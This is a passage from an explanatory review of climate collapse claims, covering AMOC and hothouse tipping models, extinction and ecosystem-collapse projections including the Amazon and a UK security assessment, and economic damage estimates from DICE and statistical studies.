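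Guo and colleagues found the same steady behaviour in a related model. The AMOC lost about 1.6 sverdrups for each degree of warming, which would leave roughly 12 sverdrups at 3°C. It fell to 6 sverdrups, a common cut-off for "collapsed", only at 7°C, and even then it recovered as the planet cooled. An AMOC can therefore be weak enough to count as "collapsed" without having tipped in the sense of the two-state equation.

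Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) also judge a collapse this century unlikely. In their analysis, strengthening winds over the Southern Ocean help keep the water moving.

René van Westen and colleagues at Utrecht University are the main dissenters. In 2024 they estimated that the AMOC begins to collapse at about 3°C of warming, and that it was more likely than not to tip this century under a middle-of-the-road scenario. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) questioned whether any fixed temperature makes sense as a threshold. When they raised carbon dioxide in the same model by 0.5 parts per million a year, the AMOC was still stable at 5.5°C of warming. At 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the actual rate of 2.6 over the past decade, it started to collapse at 2°C.

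Slow warming gives the deep ocean time to adjust along with the surface. Under fast warming, the surface water becomes lighter much sooner than the water below and stops sinking. If van Westen and colleagues are right, fast warming could therefore shut down the AMOC below the table's 4°C threshold.

But the result depends on an adjustment to the model. Before any warming, the researchers added 0.45 sverdrups of fresh water to the North Atlantic, nearly 60 times the present melt from Greenland. They defend this as a correction, because models tend to make the AMOC too stable. Under RCP4.5, a scenario not far from current policies, the AMOC began to collapse only around 2110 with the full amount, and it recovered with a smaller addition of 0.18 sverdrups.

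Guo and colleagues found no such effect of speed when they doubled and tripled emissions. But their evidence and Mehling's are not fully independent, since both teams used versions of EC-Earth. These models may also make the AMOC too stable. An important indicator of its stability is how much fresh water it carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. Observations suggest that it carries fresh water out of the basin, which makes the salt feedback destabilising. In EC-Earth3 it also carries fresh water out, but less than a tenth of the observed amount.

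The disagreement is therefore largely about how far the AMOC in the models is from the real AMOC's threshold. On present evidence, the AMOC will very likely weaken substantially this century. A complete shutdown before 2100 is unlikely, but the chance is not negligible, and the risk continues after that.

### The Hothouse Earth hypothesis

Most tipping elements would do regional damage, but the Hothouse Earth hypothesis concerns the whole planet. *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*, the 2018 paper in which Will Steffen, Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed the hypothesis, suggested that at some level of warming, perhaps around 2°C, natural feedbacks could become strong enough to carry the climate to a much hotter state even if people cut their emissions. Thawing permafrost and dying forests would release carbon, the extra warming would tip further elements, and the planet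 might eventually settle 4 to 5°C above its pre-industrial temperature.

In the earlier formula for climate sensitivity, S = 1.2 / (1 − f), ordinary feedbacks amplify warming but leave f below 1, so the warming stops at some level. A runaway requires the total feedback, f, to reach 1 over some range of temperatures. The climate would eventually settle into its new state, so the hypothesis does not imply that the oceans would boil away.

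In February 2026 Ripple, Wolf and colleagues restated the idea in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*. They distinguish a hothouse *trajectory*, the point at which the planet becomes committed to much higher temperatures, from a hothouse *state*, the far-future result. The world could enter the trajectory within decades but not reach the state for a very long time. They count ten tipping elements that could add to global warming, and cite model results in which a temporary temperature overshoot raises the risk of tipping by up to 72%. They write that science "doesn't have a precise answer" on whether the world is now at risk of entering the trajectory.

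### Do tipping cascades add tenths of a degree or several degrees?

A cascade occurs when one element tips another. In Ripple and colleagues' example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the AMOC, which shifts tropical rain, and part of the Amazon forest dries out and releases its carbon. PIK's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022) warns that such interactions can lower the thresholds of individual elements in the long run.

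The models behind these claims are simple networks in which each element follows something like the two-state equation and affects the others. The strength of each effect comes largely from an old survey of experts, according to *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales*, and for some links researchers do not know whether the effect is destabilising or stabilising. One stabilising link is that an AMOC shutdown would cool the far north and help preserve the Greenland ice. Links that researchers have tested in a full climate model have not always been strong. The 10% that Mehling and colleagues found for this century is a weak first step for a cascade from Greenland to the Amazon.

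The amount of added warming matters more for claims of collapse than the number of elements that tip. Steffen and colleagues estimated in 2018 that, with 2°C of warming, the carbon feedbacks they considered would add about 0.5°C by 2100, with a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.7°C. More than half of that came from weaker absorption of carbon by land and sea, which the projections for 2100 already account for.

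The table supports a similar conclusion. In a world 3°C warmer, abrupt permafrost thaw would add about 0.1°C by 2100, and the ice sheets would have barely begun to contribute. A large-scale collapse of permafrost would add as much as another 0.4°C, but the central estimate of its threshold is 4°C of warming. An AMOC shutdown would subtract about 0.5°C.

An additional 2°C of warming by 2100 would need a far larger source of carbon. UNEP's rule of thumb is that 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.1°C, so 2°C would take 4,000 billion tonnes, or about a century of human emissions at the present rate. Permafrost soils hold enough carbon, but they would have to release around two thirds of it in 75 years. Estimates of the carbon released by even a large-scale permafrost collapse are several times smaller.

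Guo and colleagues also tested for runaway warming by stopping emissions in their model at various temperatures. Up to 6°C, the warming stopped too. Above that, temperatures kept rising for at least the next 50 years, but that is far hotter than anyone expects this century. This is one model, and it could be missing important feedbacks.

Warming of several degrees is more plausible over much longer periods. Ripple and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by about 8°C once ice sheets and vegetation have fully responded. At that sensitivity, holding carbon dioxide at its 2024 level of 422.5 parts per million would eventually cause almost 5°C of warming. But the full response would take many thousands of years, and carbon dioxide would start to fall if people stopped emitting it.

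Clouds are a possible exception, since they could add warming quickly without releasing carbon. Ripple and colleagues point to tentative evidence that a loss of low cloud has contributed to the recent record heat. If that loss continues, the climate is more sensitive than the central estimate suggests, a possibility the projected range already includes. A highly sensitive climate is a more plausible cause of 4°C of warming this century than a cascade of tipping points.

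## Do ecological models project a collapse of living systems?

Ecological models project many more extinctions as the world warms, and abrupt change in some ecosystems. They do not project that the living world will stop supporting people. In the simulations where nearly all life died, researchers kept heating or cooling virtual planets until that happened.

People use "collapse" for three claims: that a large share of species will go extinct, that an ecosystem such as the Amazon rainforest will turn into a different kind of ecosystem, and that the biosphere will no longer provide the food, water and stable climate that people need. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, a forest can become savannah without any species going extinct, if the species that lived there also live elsewhere.

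### Extinction risk at each level of warming

Most extinction projections come from range models. A researcher maps where a species lives now, records the temperature and rainfall in those places, and assumes that the species needs those conditions. The researcher then uses a climate projection to estimate how much suitable area will remain. If too little remains, the species counts as at risk.

*Climate change extinctions* (Urban, 2024) combined 485 studies containing more than 5 million projections. Over 80% of the studies used models of this kind.

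| Warming | Species at risk of extinction (95% range) |
|---|---|
| 1.3°C | 1.6% (1.2–1.9) |
| 1.5°C | 1.8% (1.5–2.3) |
| 2.0°C | 2.7% (2.2–3.3) |
| 2.7°C | About 5% |
| 4.3°C | 14.9% (11.6–18.8) |
| 5.4°C | 29.7% (23.0–37.1) |

The headline finding, that climate change could threaten about a third of all species, comes from the last row, which assumes 5.4°C of warming by 2100. That is a full degree above the top of Hausfather's range for the highest new emissions scenario. Interpolating between Urban's figures gives roughly 6% of species at 2.9°C, the median for the medium scenario, and 8% at 3.3°C, the median for the high one. If there are 10 million species, 6% is 600,000.

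The ranges in the table are narrow because they describe the average of many studies. Estimates vary much more between methods. Some researchers use the species–area relationship, S = cAᶻ, where S is the number of species, A is the area of habitat, and c and z are constants. If z is 0.25, a typical value, losing half the habitat eventually removes 16% of the species. Averaged over all levels of warming, such models predict that 27% of species are at risk, compared with 4% for models based on a species' physiology or birth and death rates. Urban notes that species–area models tend to overestimate losses but also include rare species that other methods leave out for lack of data. Models in which species cannot move to new areas predict that 11% are at risk, compared with 6% for models in which they can move without limit.

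Observations cannot yet settle which method is right. The estimate of 1.6% of species at today's warming amounts to about 160,000 species, but scientists have attributed only 19 recorded extinctions even partly to climate change. Many extinctions go unrecorded, especially among insects and other invertebrates. Species can also die out years to millennia after the damage occurs, a delay known as extinction debt. During that time, conservation or cooling might still save them.

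### Abrupt exposure

In *The projected timing of abrupt ecological disruption from climate change*, Trisos, Merow and Pigot (2020) estimated when species will face conditions they have never experienced. They divided the world into squares 100 kilometres across and studied more than 30,000 species on land and in the sea. For each species, they found the highest annual average temperature anywhere in its range between 1850 and 2005. A species is "exposed" in a square once the projected temperature there passes that maximum. If more than 20% of the species in a square become exposed within a single decade, the square has an abrupt exposure event.

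With warming below 2°C, fewer than 2% of these local communities have such an event, compared with 15% at 4°C. Under RCP8.5, the first events occur in tropical seas before 2030, and by 2050 they also affect tropical forests and regions further from the equator.

The 15% is a share of places, not the share of species that are exposed or die out. Pigot told Carbon Brief that "exposure does not necessarily mean extinction", as Dunne (2020) reported in *Deep emissions cuts this decade could prevent 'abrupt ecological collapse'*. But in SESYNC's press release *Climate Change to Cause Abrupt Species Loss This Century* (2020), Trisos warned that with high emissions "abrupt collapses might happen much earlier than we thought", perhaps by 2030. Readers could easily take 2030 as the date when ecosystems collapse.

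Projected exposure to climate extremes can be much higher than projected extinction. *Land vertebrates increasingly exposed to multiple extreme events by 2085* (2026) projects that heatwaves will affect 63% of the average species' range by 2050 even if warming stays below 2°C, while Urban's estimate of extinction risk at 2°C is 2.7%. The gap is smaller when a study counts only species with no refuge left. *Effects of Future Climate Extreme Heat Events and Land Use Changes* (2025) projects that, in its worst scenario, 7,895 of 29,657 land vertebrate species (27%) will face extreme heat or unsuitable land use across their whole range by 2100.

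Colwell (2020) argues in *Why spatial scale matters in predicting synchrony of ecological disruption* that the model's large squares exaggerate how sudden the change will be. One square in Costa Rica contains mangroves, rainforest, cloud forest and treeless mountain tops at 3,000 metres. The mountain tops are about 15°C cooler than the coast, while the model considers up to 4°C of warming. Species could survive in cooler parts of the square or move uphill, but the model gives the whole square one temperature and keeps every species where it is. Trisos and his co-authors had acknowledged that coarse squares could make exposure look more abrupt, but Colwell objects that nobody has measured by how much.

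*Clustered warming tolerances and the nonlinear risks of biodiversity loss* (Williamson, Lu and colleagues, including Pigot, 2025) draws on laboratory measurements of 45 species of dung beetle that live together in a forest in Borneo. The beetles' upper heat limits run from 37 to 43°C. If the limits were evenly spread, each degree of warming within that range would push about 17% of the species past their limit, but 47% have limits within half a degree of 39°C. Frogs, tadpoles and trees elsewhere show similar clusters. Species that live together therefore do seem to share heat limits, which makes sudden losses plausible. But the measurements do not address Colwell's point about cooler refuges nearby, which matters most in mountains.

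### Extinctions that cause other extinctions

Range models usually treat each species separately, although predators cannot survive long without prey. In *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change*, Strona and Bradshaw (2018) tried to estimate how much these dependencies matter. They created 2,000 virtual Earths, filled them with invented species linked in food webs, and heated half of them and cooled the rest until everything died. At each step they removed the species that could no longer tolerate the local temperature. In a second version of each run they also removed animals that had lost too much of their food, and these losses could starve other animals in turn. These co-extinctions made the damage up to ten times greater, and global diversity collapsed at around 5°C above present temperatures.

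This result is the closest in the literature to a collapse of the biosphere, but there are good reasons not to apply it to the real biosphere. Life on the model planet also collapses after about 5°C of cooling. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs cooled the Earth by an estimated 16°C, yet many animals and plants survived. Strona and Bradshaw suggest that real species found refuges, which the nearly uniform temperature change in their model rules out.

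Another weakness of the heating runs is that plants probably die too early. The researchers had no measurements of the highest temperatures that plants can survive, so they inferred them from where plants grow now, but many plants can probably survive more heat than they currently experience. The median limit was 23.7°C for plants, compared with 35.0°C for animals, so plants die first as the virtual planet warms, and the animals then starve.

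Strona and Bradshaw (2022), in *Coextinctions dominate future vertebrate losses from climate and land use change*, built a more realistic version, using virtual species based on 21,143 real land vertebrates and standard climate scenarios. By 2100, the average place in their model loses 13% of its vertebrate species under SSP2-4.5, which is fairly close to current policies, 17.6% under the intermediate scenario, and 27% under SSP5-8.5.

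Co-extinctions increase the effect of the initial extinctions by 34% across all land vertebrates. The 184% increase given in the abstract covers only animals that eat other vertebrates or have similarly vulnerable diets. The 34% figure may be too low, because plants and insects never run out in the model, so plant-eaters cannot starve.

Strona and Bradshaw stress that their results describe local losses and cannot be used to estimate the number of global extinctions, because the species in the model are invented. They checked that the model reproduces today's pattern of high and low vertebrate diversity. This tests the model's starting point, so a model could pass and still get the rate of loss wrong.

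### Four simulated ecosystems

An ecosystem can also change abruptly as a whole. In *Earlier collapse of Anthropocene ecosystems driven by multiple faster and noisier drivers* (2023), Willcock, Cooper and colleagues increased the stress in four existing models until each modelled ecosystem collapsed. They began with one main stress, then added others, then added random variation to represent extreme events, and finally combined everything. The table compares a fairly weak main stress acting alone with the same stress plus strong additional stresses and strong variation.

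| Model | Main stress | Added stresses | Collapse: main stress alone | Collapse: everything combined | Time cut by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilika lagoon fishery, India | More fishers | Climate change, fish prices | 2047 | 2035 | 38% |
| Easter Island population | Tree clearing | Limits on farming, tree deaths | Year 1,179 | Year 225 | 81% |
| Forest | Rising temperature | Disturbance | Year 238 | Year 92 | 61% |
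| Lake water quality | Phosphorus pollution | Faster recycling, slower settling of phosphorus | Step 848 | Step 388 | 54% |

The forest model is simple enough to show why a second stress matters:

dv/dt = g·v(1 − v) − y·v

Here v is the share of land under trees, g is their growth rate and y is the rate at which disturbances such as clearing or disease remove them. Growth is fastest at 28°C and stops at 38°C. Bare ground is 5°C hotter than forest, so losing trees warms the land and slows the growth of those that remain. If y is 10% of the maximum growth rate, solving the equation shows that the forest can persist until the temperature under full tree cover reaches about 34.7°C. Doubling y lowers this limit to about 33.2°C, even if the climate does not change.

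Willcock and his co-authors found the same effect in all four models. Between 1.2% and 14.8% of the collapses under multiple stresses happened at a level of the main stress that would not have caused a collapse by itself. Researchers who study one stress at a time may therefore overestimate how safe an ecosystem is.

The percentages are harder to apply elsewhere. All four models contain thresholds, and the Easter Island model uses settings designed to represent one disputed theory, that the islanders destroyed their society by felling their trees. Only the fishery model gives calendar dates. It is also the most detailed, with around 100 variables, and its developers checked it against historical data, but it showed the smallest effect. Willcock and colleagues suggest that complex systems may have more ways to stabilise themselves, and that readers could treat their numbers as worst cases.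 Willcock was less guarded in a press remark that EcoWatch (2023) quotes from *The Guardian*: "We could realistically be the last generation to see the Amazon". The study did not model the Amazon's geography or rainfall.

### The Amazon

Much of the rain that falls on the Amazon returns to the air through the trees and falls again downwind, so clearing forest in one place can dry out forest far away. *Deforestation-induced drying lowers Amazon climate threshold* (Wunderling, Sakschewski et al., 2026) combines a model of local forest thresholds with calculations of where the moisture travels.

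Researchers found that, without deforestation, up to a third of the Amazon forest could become unstable above a threshold of 3.7 to 4.0°C of global warming. If people clear 22 to 28% of the forest, 62 to 77% of it could change state at only 1.5 to 1.9°C, according to Mongabay's *South America's farms depend in part on a healthy Amazon* (2026). The Potsdam Institute's *Deforestation lowers threshold for Amazon degradation to below 2°C warming* (2026) explains that the new state could be either degraded forest or savannah.

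The world will enter that lower temperature range on every emissions path that is still possible, so the outcome depends heavily on deforestation. People have already cleared about 17% of the forest, according to the UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026). Wunderling says in Mongabay's *Deforestation and warming could push Amazon to tipping point by 2040s* (2026) that the finding is partly hopeful, because it suggests that an intact forest could withstand a lot of warming.

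*Amazon forest faces severe decline* (Bultan, 2025) projects that up to 38% of the forest's mid-twentieth-century area could disappear by 2100, with 25 percentage points lost to deforestation and 13 to warming. In its projections, the risk of abrupt loss rises steeply above 2.3°C of warming, well below Wunderling's threshold for a forest without deforestation. *Amazon rainforest nearing tipping points, study finds* (Axios, 2024) reports that an earlier study in *Nature* judged it plausible that half the forest will cross tipping points by 2050 but unlikely that all of it will collapse this century.

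A large-scale Amazon dieback would be a disaster for South America's wildlife, farms and water supply, but its direct effect on global temperature would be more modest. Axios reports that the forest holds up to 20 years' worth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Releasing all of that would add about 0.4°C, by UNEP's rule of thumb.

### Planetary boundaries

People who argue that the whole biosphere is failing often cite the planetary boundaries, which Johan Rockström and colleagues first proposed in 2009. These are limits on nine kinds of human pressure: climate change, damage to living systems, land use, freshwater use, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, synthetic chemicals and plastics, ozone depletion, airborne particles and ocean acidification. By 2023 humanity had crossed the first six limits, and a 2025 update found that it had also crossed the one for ocean acidification.

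Scientists set a boundary at the limit of what they consider safe, at the cautious end of their uncertainty and before the point where they expect serious damage. For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 parts per million, and the zone of high risk starts at about 450. The concentration passed 350 in the late 1980s and reached 422.5 in 2024. Over the same period, world population grew from about 5 billion to over 8 billion.

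This history does not prove that crossing the boundary was harmless, since ice sheets respond slowly and extinctions can take a long time. But the framework has no equation for predicting failed harvests, deaths or their timing from a crossed boundary. The number of boundaries crossed, seven of nine, also does not measure how close the world is to collapse.

### The British security assessment

In January 2026 the British government published an assessment of how ecosystem collapse could affect national security. The assessment states that it is not a scientific report. It examines a "reasonable worst case", the kind of scenario governments use to prepare for emergencies, and takes its terms for uncertainty from intelligence work.

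They judge with high confidence that every critical ecosystem is "on a pathway to collapse" if current trends continue, but the dates of collapse are much less certain.

| Ecosystem | Collapse could start from | Time the change takes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs, South East Asia | 2030 | 10 years | Medium |
| Himalayas | 2030 | 50–1,000 years | Medium |
| Boreal forests, Russia and Canada | 2030 | 40–100 years | Low |
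| Mangroves, South East Asia | 2050 | Uncertain | Medium |
| Amazon rainforest | 2050 | 50–100 years | Low |
| Congo rainforest | 2050 | Uncertain | Low |

The assessment calls each of these a "realistic possibility", which it defines as a chance of about 40% to just under 50%. The summary also gives only low confidence to the dates for reefs and mangroves. The dates refer to the start of a collapse, so an Amazon that began to collapse in 2050 would finish collapsing between 2100 and 2150.

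Officials reviewed the literature and held five workshops with 81 experts, who voted on which features make an ecosystem important to Britain. The officials then selected regions with at least three of the top five features. The annex on method describes this selection but does not describe any calculation of when each ecosystem would collapse. The dates are therefore best read as official judgements informed by research, and they add little independent evidence to that research.

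Seddon (2026), in *Ecosystem collapse recognised as a critical national security issue by UK government*, welcomed the use of security methods for ecological risks. In Resilience's *Yet another apocalyptic prediction…* (2026), the climate researcher Ben Shread-Hewitt says the assessment outlines how ecological collapse could lead to anything from an economic crash to nuclear war. The published version warns of conflict and military escalation but does not mention nuclear war. A petition for a national briefing on climate and nature risks drew more than 130,000 signatures, and the House of Commons Library's *UK-EU agri-food agreement* (2026) lists a parliamentary debate on the petition for 16 November.

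The assessment's most specific warning about people is that Britain would be unlikely (a chance of about 25 to 35%) to keep its food supply secure if ecosystem collapse led countries to compete for food and Britain had not made its own supply much more resilient. Britain imports 40% of its food and, according to the assessment, could not feed its population from its own land without a wholesale change in diet.

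## What do integrated assessment models predict for the world economy?

Integrated assessment models that include climate damage predict that the world will be much richer in 2100 than it is today, though poorer than it would have been without warming. In the best-known of these models, 3°C of warming reduces world output by about 3%. Statistical studies of past temperatures and incomes often give losses of 20 to 50%. Even a 50% loss would leave the average person better off than now if the economy grows as fast as modellers usually expect. But the modellers choose that growth rate, and the models do not test whether a hotter world could sustain it.

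### Two kinds of model

Detailed-process models describe energy systems and land use, with their technologies, fuels and costs. Researchers mostly use them to work out how the world could cut its emissions and what that would cost. These models often leave out climate damage, including in the newest emissions scenarios.

Benefit-cost models are much smaller and do include damage. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* explains that these models usually rely on a damage function, an equation that estimates economic loss from global average warming. Researchers set its parameters by pooling the results of earlier studies.

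The most widely used benefit-cost model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. Governments have used it to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest version, DICE-2023, which takes its costs of cutting emissions from detailed-process models.

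### How DICE works

DICE treats the world as a single economy that makes a single product. It moves forward in steps of five years, and every step follows the same sequence:

1. People produce output using capital (machines and buildings), labour and technology.
2. Production causes emissions. Emissions per unit of output fall by about 1.5% a year at first, and governments can pay to cut them further.
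3. A small climate model turns the emissions into a concentration of carbon dioxide and then into a temperature, with a climate sensitivity of 3°C.
4. Warming removes a share of output.
5. People consume part of what is left and invest the rest, which adds to the capital available in the next step.

The equation for output is

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) × A × K⁰·³ × L⁰·⁷

where K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity, meaning how much people can make from a given amount of capital and labour. Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, and Ω is the share lost to climate damage.

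Damage in one period also lowers output somewhat in later ones, because a poorer world invests less. If a permanent 3% loss of output also cut investment by 3%, the smaller capital stock would eventually lower output by roughly another 1%. But damage never affects A or L, so technology improves on schedule and the workforce is the same size however hot the model world becomes.

DICE can find the policy that maximises human welfare over time, giving less weight to later years, or calculate the results of a policy the user chooses. If governments continue the policies of 2023, DICE projects 3.6°C of warming by 2100 and a loss of 4.4% of output in that year. With the welfare-maximising policy, warming is 2.6°C and the loss is 2.3%. Both temperatures are relative to 1765, which makes them slightly higher than conventional figures. Even allowing for this, DICE projects more warming under current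 policies than the 2.9°C that Hausfather calculated for the new medium scenario.

### The damage function

The damage function in DICE-2023 is

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

where T is warming in degrees. The coefficient appears in the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), and gives the same losses as the published article. Because the equation squares the temperature, doubling the warming quadruples the damage.

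Some economists think this is far too low, so Barrage and Nordhaus also ran DICE with a damage function based on the work of Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, who pooled many damage estimates. Barrage and Nordhaus had reservations about the sample and methods, but chose a loss of 9% at 3°C as a reasonable middle ground among Howard and Sterner's preferred results. The table extends both functions to higher temperatures.

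| Warming | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss in the Howard–Sterner version |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 3.1% | 9% |
| 4°C | 5.5% | 16% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 36% |

The 3.1% is made up of 1.6 percentage points from published studies of damage, 1 point from a study of tipping points, and 0.5 points that the modellers added by judgement for everything missing from the other two. According to Barrage and Nordhaus, the published studies generally leave out extreme events, social unrest and the loss of biodiversity, so the 0.5 points have to cover a large part of what people fear from climate change.

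Barrage and Nordhaus also warn against using the equation above 4°C, where there is very little evidence, so the bottom row of the table is only an extrapolation. The equation is a smooth curve with no thresholds, and critics argue that it misses the fat tail of catastrophic outcomes.

### Growth as an assumption

In DICE, productivity grows by about 1.7% a year at first and then more slowly, and population approaches a limit of 10.8 billion. In the working paper's current-policy run, these assumptions and the resulting investment raise world output from $118 trillion in 2015 to $774 trillion in 2100, after subtracting climate damage.

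If income per person grows by 2% a year for 75 years, it ends up about 4.4 times as large (1.02⁷⁵). Climate damage then reduces that larger income by some percentage.

| Loss in the final year | Income per person (today = 1) | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | None |
| 3% | 4.3 | 1.5 years |
| 20% | 3.5 | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.2 | 35 years |
| 77% | 1.0 | 75 years |

With a 3% loss, average income in 2100 is what it would otherwise have been in mid-2098. With a 50% loss, it is 35 years behind but still more than twice today's level. It would take a loss of about 77% (1 − 1/4.4) to leave the average person no better off than now.

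A headline that climate change will halve the world economy is easy to misread, because the loss is relative to what the economy would have been in 2100 without the warming. In these projections most people still become richer, but more slowly, whereas in the Great Depression people became poorer than they had been a few years earlier.

However, the result depends on the growth rate. At 1% a year, income only doubles in 75 years, and a loss of 53% would wipe out the gain. With no growth, any loss leaves people poorer than today. If droughts, wars or failing governments slowed growth in ways the damage function leaves out, the starting figure of 4.4 would be too high.

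Economists have a poor record of projecting world output. Barrage and Nordhaus write that in DICE "the history of output projections is a complete disaster". The 1992 version projected world output of $109 trillion in 2100, about a seventh of the current projection. Much of the difference comes from a new way of comparing currencies, but the modellers also became much more optimistic about growth. These revisions are far larger than the projected 4.4% loss from climate damage.

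In DICE, damage would not reach 77% until the world had warmed by about 15°C. This damage function could therefore hardly ever produce an economic collapse, so the absence of one in DICE's results is very weak evidence that warming would not cause one.

### Level effects and growth effects

Many economists now estimate damage directly from historical data. They ask whether each country's economy does worse than usual in years that are hotter than usual. They compare each country with itself because hot and cold countries, such as Niger and Norway, differ in much more than temperature.

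Suppose that an extra degree of heat costs a country 1% of its output in the first year. There are two ways to extend that result to 2100:

- If heat has a *level effect*, output is 1% lower for as long as the extra heat lasts. The economy still grows by 2% a year, from a slightly lower base.
- If heat has a *growth effect*, the economy grows by 1% a year instead of 2% for as long as the heat lasts. After 75 years it is 52% smaller than it would have been.

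The first year looks identical whether heat affects the level of output or its growth. To tell the two apart, researchers need to see what happens when the weather cools again. If the effect is on the level, the economy should grow faster than normal for a while as it catches up, whereas if the effect is on growth, the lost output is never recovered. A small rebound is hard to detect because national economies go up and down for so many other reasons.

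Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) wrote the most influential study to assume growth effects, *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*. They used data for 166 countries from 1960 to 2010, and removed each country's long-term trend and any shock that hit all countries in the same year. Economies did best at an average annual temperature of 13°C, and increasingly badly above that. Warming therefore helps cold countries at first and harms hot ones. The curve was nearly the same before and after 1990, so Burke and colleagues saw little sign that countries had adapted.

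"Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production" (2015) projected that, under the now-retired RCP8.5 scenario, warming would make world output in 2100 23% lower than it would otherwise be, with a 29% chance that warming would instead increase output. A version of the model that allowed for delayed effects and different responses in rich and poor countries gave losses 2.2 times as large, or about 50%.

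These projected losses rise almost linearly with temperature. The medium scenario has roughly half as much further warming as RCP8.5, which suggests a loss of about 12% under current policies.

When Burke and colleagues looked for a rebound after hot years, they found that countries did not catch up on average, although the estimates became less certain. Other economists disagree. Ishan Nath, Valerie Ramey and Peter Klenow developed a way to measure how long the effect lasts instead of assuming an answer, and their results imply that a permanent extra degree lowers output by 2 to 3%. Economic theory also gives reason to expect some catching up, because a country that falls behind can still adopt technology invented elsewhere.

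The main question is whether a permanently hotter country's economy grows more slowly every year. Historical weather is an imperfect guide because a hot year is temporary and unexpected. People may adapt to heat they know will last, which would reduce the damage. But lasting heat could also do more damage, because the savings, stored grain and groundwater that get people through one bad year run out if every year is bad.

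### Local and global temperature

Studies like these discard the effects of any shock that hits every country in the same year. This keeps them from attributing a worldwide recession to the weather, but it also excludes any damage that global warming does everywhere at once.

Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, set out to measure that missing damage. They looked at years when the whole planet was unexpectedly warm or cool, for example because of El Niño or volcanic eruptions, and followed the world economy for the next decade. One of their data sets covers 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, and the other 43 countries from 1860 onwards.

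In the broader data set, a temporary 1°C rise in global temperature lowers world output per person by 14% after six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 22%. Bilal and Känzig estimate that a permanent 1°C rise would lower it by more than 20%. When they repeated the analysis with each country's own temperature, the loss was only about 3%, in line with earlier work. Most of the global effect comes from ocean temperatures. Extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which become more common when the planet is warm, account for about half of the global effect.

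They then use this result in a growth model in which the world reaches 3°C of warming in 2100. Output per person in that year is 53% lower than it would be with no warming after 2024, with an interval of 29 to 77%. They assume that warming lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, so this large estimate does not depend on the disputed growth effects.

With growth of 2% a year, a 53% loss, the central estimate, would leave people about twice as rich as today, and a 77% loss, the top of the interval, would leave them no richer. With growth of 1% a year, even a 53% loss would leave them slightly poorer than today. This is probably the best economic evidence that 3°C of warming could end material progress.

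There are good reasons to be cautious about Bilal and Känzig's estimate. Every country shares the same global temperature, so they have no unaffected group for comparison, and any worldwide event that coincided with warm years could distort the result. They controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and the estimate held up. But the global average temperature usually changes by only 0.1 or 0.2°C from year to year, so estimating the effect of 1°C requires a large extrapolation. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that they assume the relationship holds for shocks larger than those they observed.

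The result also implies that world output per person would already be more than 20% higher without the warming since 1960. The paper argues that nobody noticed the loss because it built up slowly and ordinary economic ups and downs hid it.

Their headline figure has also risen from the 12% loss per degree in a November 2024 draft (Bilal and Känzig, 2024). Some of the increase may come from a change in what they report, since 12% is close to their present estimate for a temporary shock. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, places the study at the upper end of accepted estimates and recommends examining it carefully instead of dismissing it as an outlier.

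Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, tested the same idea by re-estimating three existing statistical models and then adding global average temperature and rainfall over land to each. The table compares world output in 2100 under SSP5-8.5 with output under a low-emissions scenario.

| Original model | Does lasting heat keep slowing growth? | Loss with local weather only | Loss with global weather added |
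|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues (2015) | Yes | 28% | 86% |
| Kahn and colleagues (2021) | No, countries adapt | 4% | 19% |
| Kotz and colleagues (2024) | No, countries adapt more slowly | 11% | 40% |

Neal and colleagues find that the average loss rises from about 11% to about 40%, which matches the middle of the three models. The 86% loss would leave people poorer than today even with growth of 2% a year, but it depends on combining permanent growth effects with an emissions path that is no longer plausible. The models without permanent growth effects give losses of at most 40%.

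The two teams explain the global effect differently. Neal and colleagues suspect trade is responsible, because a country with a failed harvest can normally import food, but not if harvests fail in many places at once. They have not yet tested this. Bilal and Känzig found that trade alone could not account for the gap between local and global estimates, and emphasise extreme weather instead. The explanation matters for predictions of collapse because simultaneous failures that spread through trade resemble a risk cascade much more than a general decline in productivity does.

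### The retracted Potsdam study

The third model in the table comes from *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), which its authors have since withdrawn. The study used 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions and concluded that the world would lose 19% of its income within 26 years, regardless of future emissions. The press widely reported this as a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. With high emissions, the study projected a loss of 62% in 2100.

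In August 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who co-wrote the 2015 study, showed that much of the result depended on Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999 came from a different source than the later ones and had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for price differences. This created a huge false jump in income between 1999 and 2000. Without Uzbekistan, the loss in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, according to press coverage reposted in Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll*. Hsiang said that most people had long considered even a 20% loss "an insanely large number".

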